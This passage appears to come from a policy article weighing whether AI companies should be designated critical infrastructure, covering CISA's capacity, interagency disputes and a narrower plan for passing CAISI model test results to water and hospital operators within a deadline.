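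Designation could give AI companies free security software, threat intelligence and help with incidents. This might indirectly benefit water companies, because better security at an AI company makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a model and so shorten the notice period. It could also help hospitals that rely on an AI service for daily work.

Designation would do little to make a water company replace its pump controls. It mainly brings federal support, and by itself it neither requires AI companies to share test results with operators nor gives operators money to act on them. CISA, already short of staff, would also have another sector to look after. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects departments to dispute who would lead. Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken a more prominent role in AI security under President Trump.

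A narrower version could bring most of the benefit with less disruption. The government could list the AI services whose failure would stop an essential service and protect them within the existing information technology sector. CAISI would keep testing models, and CISA would have to tell operators what the results meant for them. A deadline for passing on those results, such as 72 hours, would help a water company more than a new sector label would.
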